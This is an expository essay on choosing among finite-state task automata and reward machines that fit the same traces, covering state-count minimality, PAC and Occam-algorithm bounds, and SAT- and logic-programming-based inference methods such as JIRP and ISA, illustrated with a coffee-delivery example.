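# Choosing the simplest task automaton: state counts, description length and priors

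## Task automata and the tie among machines that fit the same traces

A task automaton is a finite-state machine that reads a sequence of events and tracks whether, or how far, an agent has carried out a task. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves its behaviour through trial and reward, use these machines for tasks in which the reward depends on the past. For example, an agent that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office earns a reward on entering the office only if it picked up coffee earlier. The agent's position doesn't show whether it did, but an automaton can record the pickup by moving to a state that means "has coffee".

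Engineers can write task automata by hand, but the work is slow, and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) warns that it invites specification errors, which can make a robot behave in ways nobody wanted. This has led to interest in algorithms that infer the machine from recorded episodes. Many machines always fit a finite record but give different results on future episodes, and the algorithm has to return one of them. Most algorithms return a machine with the fewest states. The usual defence is Occam's razor, the maxim that the simplest explanation is the best, but "simplest" has several meanings for a machine, and they do not always lead to the same choice.

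### Machines, traces and samples

The most basic task automaton is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It consists of a finite set of states *Q*, an alphabet Σ of events, a start state *q*₀, a set *F* of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and event. The machine begins in *q*₀, moves once for each event it reads, and accepts the sequence if it stops in a state in *F*. The sequences it accepts form its language, and a language is regular if some DFA accepts it. A task is therefore a language if we define it as the set of event sequences that count as success.

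The DFA is complete because δ covers every state and event. Some definitions allow missing transitions. In *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021), a machine stops and rejects when it has no transition for the next event. *An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic* (Straubing and Weil, 2010) gives the standard way to complete such a machine: add one non-accepting state, send every missing transition there, and let no transition leave it. This dead state is how a DFA represents irreversible failure, and state counts here always include it.

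A reward machine is a task automaton that outputs a reward on each transition. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, illustrate the idea with an office floor drawn as a grid, containing a coffee machine, an office and some decorations that break if the agent steps on them. A labelling function watches the agent and reports which of these high-level events occur at each step. The reward machine waits in its first state until the agent reaches the coffee or a decoration. A decoration ends the episode with no reward. Coffee moves the machine to a second state, from which a decoration again ends the episode with nothing, while the office ends it with a reward of 1. (Toro Icarte and colleagues also allow machines that output whole reward functions; the version that outputs plain numbers is the one that most learners try to infer.)

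A learner infers a task automaton from traces, each of which records the sequence of high-level events in one episode, together with the episode's label or rewards. A sample is the finite set of traces available to the learner, and a machine is consistent with the sample if it gives every trace in it the recorded label or rewards. Samples can be small by design. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019), the agent acts on its current machine and stores a trace only when the rewards it receives contradict that machine, and the algorithm then infers a new one.

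Trace labels also differ in how much information they give. A plain DFA only accepts or rejects a trace, so a rejected trace may come from an episode that failed or from one that was unfinished. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) separates these cases by labelling each trace as goal, dead end or incomplete. Its automata have a built-in rejecting state for dead ends, whereas a learner with only two labels has to infer that it needs one.

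### The coffee task

We use one small example throughout, with three events: the agent gets coffee (*c*), enters the office (*o*) or tramples a plant (*d*). Only one event can occur at a time, and the trace omits steps on which nothing happens. In practice, several events can occur on the same step. For example, the coffee automaton of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues needs a separate edge for a tile that holds both the coffee and the office.

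The intended task is to get coffee and then reach the office without trampling a plant. The intended machine has four states: the start, "has coffee", success and a dead state. From the start, *c* leads to "has coffee", *d* leads to the dead state, and *o* changes nothing. From "has coffee", *o* leads to success, *d* leads to the dead state, and *c* changes nothing. Success and failure are final, so the success and dead states loop on every event.

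Now suppose the learner has seen only four traces, none of which includes harm to a plant. The trace *co* is labelled as accepted, and the empty trace, *c* and *o* are labelled as rejected.

### A machine that fits any sample

It is easy to build a machine consistent with the sample. The prefix tree has one state for each distinct prefix of the sample's traces, and each event leads from a prefix to the one that is longer by that event. For the coffee sample it has four states, for the empty trace, *c*, *o* and *co*, and only the *co* state is accepting. Adding a dead state as the target of all missing transitions makes the machine complete and brings the total to five states.

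The resulting automaton accepts only *co*, so it rejects an episode in which the agent visits the coffee machine twice before going to the office. Merrill notes that a learner can always build such a tree, but that its size grows in proportion to the sample and it will not generalise to new strings. Some of its states may also have no label marking them as accepting or rejecting. In *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*, Heule and Verwer give an example with five strings over two letters. The tree has eight states, three of which are unlabelled because no string in the sample ends there.

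Generalisation begins when the learner merges states. If it merges the start state with the state after *o*, it assumes that visiting the office without coffee does not change progress on the task. That assumption constrains what the machine does on every trace that begins with *o*. Merging also shrinks the tree, which is one reason people who want a machine that generalises look for a small one. But the number of states would be a poor guide if it depended on how someone drew the machine.

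### Why the state count belongs to the task

Two different DFAs can accept the same language. Straubing and Weil give the example of the strings over *a* and *b* that contain *aaa*. One DFA for this language tracks the last two letters read. Another tracks only how many *a*'s it has just read in a row, and has fewer states.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem explains why the second machine is as small as possible. Two traces *u* and *v* are equivalent for a language *L* if, for every continuation *w*, *uw* and *vw* are both in *L* or both outside it. If a DFA for *L* reaches the same state after *u* and after *v*, it gives the same result for every continuation, so *u* and *v* are equivalent. Non-equivalent traces therefore lead to different states, and a complete DFA for *L* has at least as many states as there are classes of equivalent traces. The number of classes is finite precisely when *L*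 is regular, and in that case the classes can serve as the states of a DFA that meets this bound. Any two smallest complete DFAs for *L* are identical except possibly for the names of their states.

The intended coffee task has four classes, represented by the empty trace, *c*, *co* and *d*. The continuation *o* separates *c* from the empty trace and from *d*, the continuation *co* separates the empty trace from *d*, and *co* differs from the other three because it is already a success. Any machine for the task therefore needs at least four states. Because this minimum depends only on the language, *Asymptotic enumeration of Minimal Automata* (2011) can treat the size of the minimal automaton as the language's space complexity.

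Size alone does not distinguish good guesses from bad ones, though. The completed prefix tree accepts only *co*, and the smallest DFA for that language also has four states, because the tree's state for *o* merges with the dead state. Pure memorisation therefore takes as many states here as the intended task.

### Counting the ties

By the same reasoning, any DFA consistent with the coffee sample needs at least three states. It must send the empty trace, *c* and *co* to different states, because it accepts only *co* of the three, and a further *o* leads to acceptance after *c* but not after the empty trace. Three states are enough, and the sample then does not determine most of the transitions.

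| State | on *c* | on *o* | on *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | to "has coffee" | start or "has coffee" (2 choices) | any state (3) |
| Has coffee | any state (3) | to accepting | any state (3) |
| Accepting | any state (3) | any state (3) | any state (3) |

Only two entries are fixed. An *o* at the start must lead to one of the two non-accepting states. Three other transitions out of the non-accepting states can each lead to any of the three states, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The accepting state's three transitions give another 27, because no trace in the sample continues after success. The total is 2 × 27 × 27 = 1,458 machines.

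The 1,458 machines all describe different tasks. In each one, all three states are reachable and no two are equivalent, so it is the smallest DFA for its language, and by the uniqueness result no two machines share a language. In *Aspects of Enumeration and Generation with a String Automata Representation*, Almeida, Moreira and Reis (2009) counted the minimal DFAs over three letters and found 112 with two states, 41,928 with three and 26,617,614 with four. Four short traces have thus ruled out every two-state task and all but about one in 29 of the three-state tasks, which is a lot for so little data, though many three-state tasks still fit.

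Background knowledge reduces the number of tied machines. If the learner knows that success is final, the accepting state loops back to itself on every input, and 54 machines remain. These include 18 odd ones in which trampling a plant at the start immediately completes the task.

The intended machine is not among the 54 or the 1,458. It needs four states, one of them a dead state. None of the three-state machines has a dead state, because each of their states either accepts or can still lead to acceptance. A learner that always picks a machine with the fewest states will therefore get this task wrong on this sample, whichever tied machine it returns.

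Larger samples have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016) look for every smallest DFA consistent with a given sample. They call a transition free if no string in the sample uses it. A free transition can end in any state without affecting the fit, so they force it to loop back to its own state. That convention would cut the 1,458 coffee machines to two, but it also adds the substantive assumption that an event never seen in a given state leaves the machine in that state.

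Ties were common even with the convention in the experiments on random machines of 5 to 12 states over two letters. With five strings per state of the original machine, 77 to 100 of every 100 instances had more than one smallest DFA. With ten strings per state, 25 to 52 did, and with twenty-five, 5 to 20 did. More data breaks ties, but an agent with few successful episodes may not collect enough strings per state.

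No amount of data will break some ties. Xu and colleagues note that several reward machines can encode the same reward function. These machines agree on every attainable trace, meaning every trace that can occur in the given environment, and differ only on other sequences. In a building without plants, the intended machine and one that ignores *d* would give the same rewards in every episode. The difference would matter only if someone used the machine in a building with plants.

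### Two questions inside "minimal"

The tie is easy to miss because the word "minimal" has two uses. In automata theory, the minimal DFA is the smallest one that accepts a fixed language, and it is unique. Shehab and colleagues use the word in a similar way when they define a minimal reward machine as one with the fewest nodes among machines that induce the same optimal behaviour. In Xu and colleagues, a minimal machine has the fewest states among all those consistent with the sample, whatever their languages, so it need not be unique. Heule and Verwer make this explicit by describing their goal as a "(non-unique) smallest DFA".

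A learner that works from a sample must therefore choose both a machine size and a particular machine of that size. The fewest-states rule determines only the size. The choice among machines of that size then depends on which one the search program finds first, or on a convention such as the forced loops.

Choosing a larger size does not settle the second question either. Suppose somebody tells the learner that the automaton has four states and that trampling a plant at the start leads to a dead state. By the same kind of count, 3,072 distinct tasks still fit the coffee sample. If success is final, 48 fit, including the intended task.

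There are four main ways to choose among machines that fit the same traces. The first is to take a machine with the fewest states and accept any of those that tie. The second is to take the machine with the shortest description in bits, often adding the bits needed to encode the data given the machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar learner, which minimises the length of its rules plus a penalty for each example they fail to cover. The third is to give every machine a probability, called a prior, before seeing any traces, and then update it using the sample. The fourth is to fix a limit on size and take a most restrictive machine that fits, meaning that no other consistent machine within the limit accepts a strictly smaller set of traces.

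## The learning-theory case for small machines

Computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computing time a learner needs, offers a mathematical defence of the fewest-states rule that does not depend on taste. There are few small machines, so it is unlikely that any wrong one among them will fit a large sample by luck. The argument takes only a few lines, and most of the disagreement about it concerns its assumptions.

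### What a PAC learner has to achieve

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard framework in 1984. A learner sees examples drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution and labelled by a target rule, but knows neither the distribution nor the rule. Here the examples are traces and the target is the intended machine. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) defines a hypothesis's error as the probability that it disagrees with the target on a new example from the same distribution. A learner succeeds if, for every target and distribution, it has a high probability of returning a hypothesis with small error. Its output is then called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

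To make this precise, we choose the error we will tolerate, ε, and the probability with which we allow the learner to exceed it, δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 per cent of samples should lead to a machine that mislabels no more than one trace in ten. In general, neither number can be zero, because a random sample may repeat one uninformative trace, and a rare kind of trace may never appear.

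### Ruling out the bad machines

Kanade (2017), in the lecture notes *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*, bounds the probability that an inaccurate machine fits all the data. The finite set H of machines is fixed before seeing any data, and a machine is bad if its error is at least ε. A bad machine labels a random trace correctly with probability at most 1 − ε. The traces are independent, so it labels all *m* of them correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). With ε = 0.1, the probability that a bad machine labels every trace correctly is at most 0.66 for four traces and less than one in three million for 150.

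That calculation covers one machine chosen in advance. The learner chooses its machine after seeing the sample, so we need to know how likely it is that any bad machine survives. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Since H contains at most |H| bad machines, the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

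m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With a sample of this size, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every machine in H that fits the sample has an error below ε, so the learner can return any of them.

The required number of traces depends on the size of H only through its logarithm, so H can be very large. It does not depend on the length of the traces. Halving ε doubles the required number, but cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.01 adds only about 16 traces when ε is 0.1.

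### The bound for DFAs

To apply the bound, we count machines with *n* states and *k* events. Each of the kn transitions can lead to any of *n* states, which gives n^(kn) possibilities, and each state either accepts or does not, which adds a factor of 2^n. If the first state is always the start state, there are at most n^(kn) · 2^n machines. They include a machine for every task that needs *n* states or fewer, because we can pad a smaller machine with unreachable states. The numbers below are for three events, as in the coffee task, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

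| States | Machines, at most | Traces that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 86 |
| 3 | 157,464 | 150 |
| 4 | 268,435,456 | 225 |
| 8 | about 1.2 × 10^24 | 585 |
| 10 | about 1.0 × 10^33 | 791 |

The number of traces needed grows only slightly faster than the number of states, even though the number of machines grows far faster. These trace counts are somewhat too high because the count of machines includes many copies of each task. Almeida and colleagues' counts of minimal DFAs, together with the two one-state tasks, give 42,042 distinct tasks with at most three states and 26,659,656 with at most four. With these numbers in place of |H|, 137 traces suffice for at most three states and 201 for at most four.

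The same reasoning applies to reward machines if we count a trace as mislabelled whenever the machine gives any wrong reward on it. If each transition outputs 0 or 1, there are n^(kn) · 2^(kn) machines, and learning a four-state machine takes 280 traces. The number of possible inputs affects this count more. If the three events can occur together or not at all, each step has eight possible inputs, and learning a four-state DFA takes 502 traces.

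The bound applies to a fewest-states learner even if the learner doesn't know *n*. If the intended machine has four states, it fits every sample, so the learner never returns a larger machine and its output always belongs to the four-state class. If the traces are random draws, 225 are therefore enough for the stated error, even if the learner began with no limit on size.

The prefix tree, which memorises the sample, gets no such benefit. For *m* distinct traces there are 2^m possible labellings, and each gives a different tree. The natural logarithm of that number is about 0.69m, which exceeds the 0.1m that the bound allows when ε is 0.1. Both quantities grow in proportion to *m*, so more data never helps.

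### When the size is unknown

The engineer using the learner usually does not know the size of the intended machine either, so cannot tell whether 225 traces are enough. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: Regularization*, examines a standard answer called structural risk minimization. The engineer lists several classes in advance and divides the permitted failure probability among them. The learner then chooses the hypothesis with the lowest sum of its error on the sample and a penalty for its class.

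Suppose the engineer allows up to ten states and gives each size a tenth of δ. By the derivation above, with a probability of at least 95 per cent, every consistent machine of every allowed size *n* has an error below (1/m)(ln|Hₙ| + ln(10/δ)), where Hₙ is the class of *n*-state machines. This bound rises with *n*, so structural risk minimization selects a machine with the fewest states among those that make no mistakes on the sample.

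Sterkenburg defends such a preference with an idea called luckiness, which applies even if we do not believe that the truth is simple. An engineer who treats all machines of up to ten states alike needs 791 traces. An engineer who divides δ by size needs 248 if the intended machine turns out to have four states, which is 543 fewer, and 814 if it has ten, which is only 23 more. If 248 traces instead lead to a nine-state machine, its error ceiling is about 0.29, which is a reason to collect more data or reconsider the class.

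I think this is the best learning-theory argument for the fewest-states rule, because it doesn't depend on real tasks being small. But the engineer has to fix the order of the classes before seeing the data, and the argument would work equally well for an order based on something other than size.

### Occam algorithms

The counting argument still works if the learner returns a machine larger than the smallest one, as long as it is not too much larger. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved this in 1987 for what they called Occam algorithms. Kearns and Vazirani (1994) give a more general version in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*. Let ℓ be the length of the examples, *s* the number of bits in the shortest description of the target, and *m* the number of examples. An (α, β)-Occam algorithm, with α ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β < 1, returns a hypothesis that fits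 the sample and is at most (ℓs)^α · m^β bits long. By the theorem, any such algorithm that runs in polynomial time is an efficient PAC learner.

The argument requires β to be below 1, so that the output grows more slowly than the sample. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) strings of at most *L* bits, so the natural logarithm of the number of possible outputs is roughly 0.69L. If *L* is a constant *A* times m^β, the bound requires εm to exceed about 0.69A · m^β + ln(1/δ). The left side grows faster than the right as *m* increases, so a large enough sample always satisfies this inequality. A table that stores the whole sample fails, because it needs ℓ + 1 bits for every example.

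The sample these algorithms need can be very large, however. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* (Li, Tromp and Vitányi, 2003) gives an explicit formula for its size. With *A* = 28 bits, enough to number every four-state machine over three events, and ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 as before, the formula gives 389 traces for β = 0, about 151,000 for β = 0.5, and a 26-digit number for β = 0.9. The theorem allows a good deal of excess size in principle, but a robot's designer could use the guarantee only if β were close to zero.

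A fewest-states learner achieves β = 0, because its output never has more states than the intended machine. It fails the condition on running time, because finding the smallest consistent DFA is NP-hard. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent machine even polynomially close in size to the smallest. The error bound holds regardless of how long the search takes.

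### From learning back to compression

Short output implies learning, and in 1990 Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt showed that the converse holds for classes that are closed under exception lists. A class is closed in this sense if an efficient procedure can take any hypothesis and a finite list of examples and reverse the hypothesis's labels on exactly those examples. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, lists DFAs over a fixed alphabet among these classes. For a DFA, we can build a prefix tree for the exceptions and put it in front of the machine. A trace that leaves the tree continues from the state that the original machine would have reached.

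Board and Pitt's construction turns any PAC learner for such a class into an Occam algorithm. It runs the learner on examples drawn at random from the sample, with ε set to m^(−1/(k+1)) for a suitable constant *k* (unrelated to the number of events). With high probability, the learner returns a hypothesis that is wrong on at most εm = m^(k/(k+1)) of the sample's examples, and an exception list corrects these errors. Since the number of exceptions grows more slowly than *m*, a large enough *k* keeps the whole output within the required limit.

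The construction did not fully meet the definition of Blumer and colleagues, because the size of its output could depend on δ and the algorithm received δ and the target's size as inputs. The definition allows neither. Keinath-Esmail closes this gap for the version of the theorem based on the richness of the set of possible outputs, by deriving suitable values from the sample size. Li and colleagues extend the converse to learners that take more than polynomial time, which is relevant to DFAs because exact searches for the smallest DFA can take that long.

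These results closely connect learning with compression, but they do not show that a learner should compress. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) point out in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that the converse shows only that an Occam algorithm exists for these classes. Another PAC learner for the same class may do just as well.

### Counting machines or preferring simple ones

The derivation uses the number of machines in H but nothing about what they are like, so any other set with the same number of hypotheses would give the same result. Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, before the theorem existed. Sterkenburg (2023), in an earlier paper also titled *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, quotes Pearl's remark that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis".

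Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* gives an error guarantee for a deliberately strange learner, which considers only programs whose number in a list of all programs is a prime no greater than the sample size *n*. There are about n/ln n such primes, so the probability that any program with error *q* or more fits the sample is at most about n(1 − q)^n / ln n, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Most of these programs are long because their numbers are enormous, but the guarantee holds because there are few of them.

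The coffee task is a less artificial example. Suppose the designer knows that success is final and that trampling a plant before success always leads to a dead state. In four-state machines that obey these rules and have a start, an intermediate state, an accepting state and a dead state, only the *c* and *o* transitions from the first two states are undetermined. There are therefore 4^4 = 256 such machines, including the intended one. Although these machines are larger, 86 traces suffice for this class, compared with 150 for all three-state machines, because background knowledge leaves fewer candidates.

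In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2020), Herrmann extends this point by defining an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers as many hypotheses as an Occam algorithm would, but only the most complex ones in the class. It needs the same sample size. Herrmann argues that if the 1987 theorem justifies a preference for simple hypotheses, the parallel theorem justifies a preference for complex ones.

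Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that the two algorithms are not equivalent. Their first, technical reason is that many systems of representation have no most complex hypothesis. For example, we can always make a DFA larger by adding an unreachable state. Their second and more important reason is that a learner can return a consistent hypothesis only if its class contains one, and the usual way to ensure this is to include the target. An Occam algorithm's size limit is never below the size of the target, so its class always includes the target. A learner restricted to an arbitrary set of machines needs some prior reason to expect that set to contain the target or something close to it.

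Herrmann had argued that Occam algorithms also need a tacit assumption that the restricted class contains something similar enough to the target to fit the sample. The reply succeeds against that objection, but Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that it does less to support simplicity itself. Size is useful because the search can start at the lowest value and increase it step by step until the target is within range, but they grant that another discrete measure with a lowest value could do the same. They conclude that Occam algorithms are useful in practice but do not show that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They suggest that the philosophical passages in the 1987 paper were "decorative prose".

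Sterkenburg still gives simplicity a role, but as a property of hypothesis classes instead of single hypotheses. One measure of a class's complexity is its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that its members can label in every possible way. The class of tasks with at most three states over three events has 42,042 members, too few to produce all 65,536 possible labellings of 16 traces, so its VC dimension is at most 15. A class with a lower VC dimension has better learning guarantees, which is a reason to keep the class as simple as our knowledge of the problem permits.

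On this account, a state limit and the designer's rules about plants are both ways to keep the class simple, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either. Sterkenburg agrees with the computer scientist Pedro Domingos that the guarantee is useful only if the class, chosen before anyone looks at the data, happens to contain a good hypothesis. For every domain in which the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another in which the more complex one is. The case for counting states therefore depends on the empirical question of whether the tasks people want done tend to have few states.

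### Which traces the guarantee covers

The bound concerns errors on traces drawn in the same way as the sample. The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects that people use beliefs to guide action, and that actions can change the distribution from which the data came. Sterkenburg accepts this as a limit on the scope of statistical learning theory. This limit is serious for an agent that infers a reward machine while learning to act, because its traces change as its behaviour does. In Xu and colleagues' method, the agent also stores only traces that contradict its current machine, so its sample is not a random draw even while its behaviour stays the same.

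Suppose that, during random exploration, one coffee episode in a hundred includes a trampled plant and a later delivery. The three-state machine that ignores plants mislabels only those episodes, so its error is 1 per cent. That is well below the threshold of ε = 0.1, and the machine has a 22 per cent chance of fitting all 150 traces in a random sample. But if an agent trains on this machine, it may find that the shortest route to the office crosses the plants. If the agent then takes that route every time, the machine mislabels every episode.

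A smaller ε would help with rare failures, but for four-state machines, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the number of traces required from 225 to 22,404. Even then, the bound guarantees low error only under the original behaviour, and several different machines may achieve that low error.

The bound also does not identify the intended machine among those that fit the traces. If the engineer fixes the class of machines with up to four states in advance, 225 traces give the same guarantee for every consistent machine in the class, including a three-state machine that ignores plants. Dividing δ among ten sizes instead gives the smaller machine a tighter bound. With 248 traces, the upper limit on error is about 7 per cent for three states and 10 per cent for four, although the intended machine's actual error is zero.

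## How solvers search for the fewest-state reward machine

The counting argument gives the same guarantee for every consistent machine of a given size, but an agent has to act on one of them. The search program determines which one, and most programs look for a machine with the fewest states.

The reasons for seeking the fewest states are largely practical. The search needs no prior over tasks and no weight for balancing size against fit. It ends with a machine that fits and a proof that no smaller one does. A smaller machine also leaves the agent less to learn. Xu and colleagues train their agent with QRM, which keeps a separate table of action values for each state of the reward machine. On an office floor of 9 by 12 squares with four possible moves, each extra state adds 432 values to learn. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*,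 add that small machines help people interpret problems whose reward structure is unclear.

### Turning traces into a formula

Xu and colleagues call their method JIRP, short for joint inference of reward machines and policies. It checks whether any reward machine with *k* states fits the sample, starting at *k* = 1 and adding a state until one does. This problem is NP-complete, so they pass it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

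Corazza and colleagues spell out the formula in a version that extends JIRP's. If all rewards are 0 or 1, it needs three kinds of variables:

- next(*p*, *e*, *q*) is true if event *e* takes the machine from state *p* to state *q*.
- pays(*p*, *e*) is true if the machine outputs a reward of 1 when event *e* occurs in state *p*.
- at(*u*, *p*) is true if the machine is in state *p* after reading *u*, where *u* is a prefix of some trace in the sample.

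Four sets of constraints connect them:

1. After the empty prefix, the machine is in its start state and no other.
2. Each state and event have exactly one next state.
3. If the machine is in *p* after *u*, and *e* leads from *p* to *q*, then it is in *q* after *ue*.
4. If the machine is in *p* after *u*, then its reward for *e* in *p* equals the reward that the sample records at that step.

The coffee sample is shorter in this form because a reward trace records the reward at every step. Two traces, *co* with rewards 0 and 1 and *o* with reward 0, contain the same information as the four labelled traces used so far.

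With *k* = 1, the machine is always in state 1. The trace *o* requires pays(1, *o*) to be false, and the last step of *co* requires it to be true. No assignment satisfies both, so the solver reports failure and *k* becomes 2.

The new formula has 26 variables: 12 for transitions, 6 for rewards and 8 for the machine's position after each of the four prefixes. The machine starts in state 1, so neither *c* nor *o* can be rewarded there. After *c*, *o* must be rewarded, so the machine can't still be in state 1. This forces next(1, *c*, 2) and pays(2, *o*) to be true. The other five transitions have two possible targets each, and the other three rewards can be 0 or 1, so 2⁸ = 256 machines fit, half of which reward the agent for trampling a plant at the start.

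A reward machine needs only two states here, whereas a DFA needs three, because the reward is attached to the transition and no separate state has to mark success. The intended task also needs three states instead of four. Success and irreversible failure both give no further reward, so a machine that outputs only rewards can use one state for both.

### Learning while the agent acts

JIRP alternates between this search and reinforcement learning. The agent uses its current machine to choose actions, and updates its action values until an episode's rewards differ from those the machine predicts. JIRP then adds that episode's trace, called a counterexample, to the sample and solves for a new smallest machine.

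Suppose the first machine has one state and never gives a reward. The agent happens to deliver coffee and receives a reward, so the trace *co* is added to the sample. The smallest machine that fits the sample now gives a reward for every visit to the office. The agent then goes straight to the office and receives nothing. No one-state machine can fit both *co* and the new trace *o*, so the next machine needs a second state.

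Suppose the solver then returns a machine that ignores plants. In a later episode the agent gets coffee, tramples a plant and enters the office, but receives no reward. A two-state machine can fit this trace, *cdo*, only by returning to its start state when the agent tramples the plant, as if the agent had dropped the coffee. A third state is needed only when the agent fetches another coffee after trampling the plant, enters the office and still receives no reward, which gives the trace *cdco*. The loop corrects an error only when the machine predicts a different reward from the one the agent receives.

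Solving after every counterexample would take a lot of computation, so Xu and colleagues collect counterexamples over batches of 30 episodes in their office experiments and 100 in a driving task. To keep some of what it has learned, the agent copies action values from a state in the old machine to a state in the new one if the two give the same rewards for every possible continuation.

### What the convergence guarantee requires

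Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 as the number of episodes goes to infinity. This holds if the agent keeps exploring, each new machine is a smallest consistent one, and the episodes are long enough.

The first step of the proof is to show that the machine eventually stops changing. The true machine fits every sample, so a smallest consistent machine never has more states than the true one. Only finitely many machines are that small, and each counterexample permanently rules out the machine it contradicts. A rejected machine is therefore never chosen again, so the changes must end. If the final machine were still wrong on some attainable trace, it would also be wrong on one short enough to fit in an episode. Continued exploration would almost surely produce that trace and force another change, which is a contradiction.

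This proof uses the fewest-states rule only to keep the set of candidate machines finite. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove a related result that doesn't need the rule. They show that a learner choosing from any finite set of automata containing the target can meet only finitely many counterexamples. An engineer who knew an upper limit on the size of the task automaton could therefore use a different tie-breaker, and the learned machine would still eventually stop changing. The advantage of the fewest-states rule is that it doesn't require knowing this limit.

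The theorem requires very long episodes, of at least 2^(m+1) · (n + 1) − 1 steps for an environment with *m* states and a true machine with *n*. The bound is exponential because different places can produce the same events, so the proof uses sets of places where the agent might be, and there can be 2^m such sets. With a three-state machine, an environment of ten squares requires at least 8,191 steps, and the 108 squares of the office floor require about 2.6 × 10³³. Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps there, so the theorem does not cover their experiments, although the condition is only sufficient and may be far from necessary.

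The experiments also differ from the theorem in a second way. SAT solving does not scale to large problems, so Xu and colleagues ran their tests with a faster method adapted from the RPNI algorithm. It builds a prefix tree and merges states one pair at a time, keeping each merge that leaves the machine consistent. This takes polynomial time but may not find the smallest machine, so the guarantee no longer holds. The agent still reached an optimal policy in the office tasks within 150,000 training steps, while two methods that did not learn a machine reached only 60 per cent of the optimal average reward within 200,000. These results are good evidence for learning a reward machine, but they don't show whether it has to be the smallest.

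### Fewest states, then fewest rules

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use a similar loop in their method ISA (Induction of Subgoal Automata), with a different kind of solver. Their solver, ILASP, is an inductive logic programming system that searches for a set of logical rules that accounts for given examples. In ISA, one kind of rule creates an edge between two states of the automaton, and another blocks the edge under some condition. An edge with no blocking rule is always open, so the edge from the start to "has coffee" needs a rule that blocks it on any step without coffee.

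ISA's template has an initial, an accepting and a rejecting state, though in practice ISA leaves out the accepting or rejecting state until a trace requires it. If no set of transition rules fits the traces, ISA adds an ordinary state and tries again. Once there are enough states, ILASP returns the smallest set of rules that fits. ISA therefore minimises states first and rules second, whereas JIRP accepts any machine with the fewest states.

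The user also has to set a limit, κ, on the number of edges from one state to another, and the result has the fewest states only among automata within that limit. The limit can affect the state count. If either coffee or tea is acceptable, a limit of one edge may require a separate state for each drink.

On a small sample, the second criterion can select a machine that ignores which events occur. The coffee sample has no dead-end trace, so ISA omits the rejecting state and needs only three states. Of the 54 three-state DFAs in which success is final, the one with the fewest rules has two unconditional edges, from the start to the middle state and from there to success. It accepts after any two events. Real traces usually include steps on which nothing happens, and these would soon rule out such a machine. But each condition on an edge makes the rule set longer, so ISA adds one only if the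 traces or its structural constraints require it.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe a more realistic case, an office layout in which the agent cannot reach the office without first passing the coffee machine. An automaton learned from that layout alone does not require coffee. To fix this, they learn one automaton from many layouts, 50 in the office experiments, and keep the same tie-breaker.

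### Copies, ties and the solver's internal order

A solver can waste a lot of time on copies of the same machine that differ only in their state names. If the start state's name is fixed, the other states of an *n*-state machine can be named in (n − 1)! ways, which is 2 for three states and 362,880 for ten. The solver may have to rule out every copy of each candidate before it can report that no machine of a given size exists.

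Symmetry breaking adds constraints that allow only one naming. ISA numbers the states in the order a breadth-first search from the start would reach them, following edges in a fixed order. We can number the intended coffee DFA the same way by trying the events in the order *c*, *o*, *d*. The start is state 1. From there, *c* leads to "has coffee", which becomes state 2, and *d* leads to the dead state, which becomes state 3. Success becomes state 4 because the search reaches it only from state 2. This leaves only one of the six possible namings. Ulyantsev and colleagues use this breadth-first numbering in SAT formulas for DFAs.

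These constraints speed up the search but don't break ties between machines for different tasks. If the start state's name is fixed, 2,916 three-state DFAs fit the four labelled coffee traces, and the constraints reduce these to the 1,458 machines counted earlier, each for a different task.

If a solver stops at the first solution, its choice among these tasks depends on which variable it sets first, which value it tries first and, in some programs, a random seed, rather than on the number of states. For example, a solver that tries "false" before "true" would tend to set unconstrained rewards to 0, so its reward machine would probably not reward trampling plants. A solver that tries "true" first might well return a machine that does.

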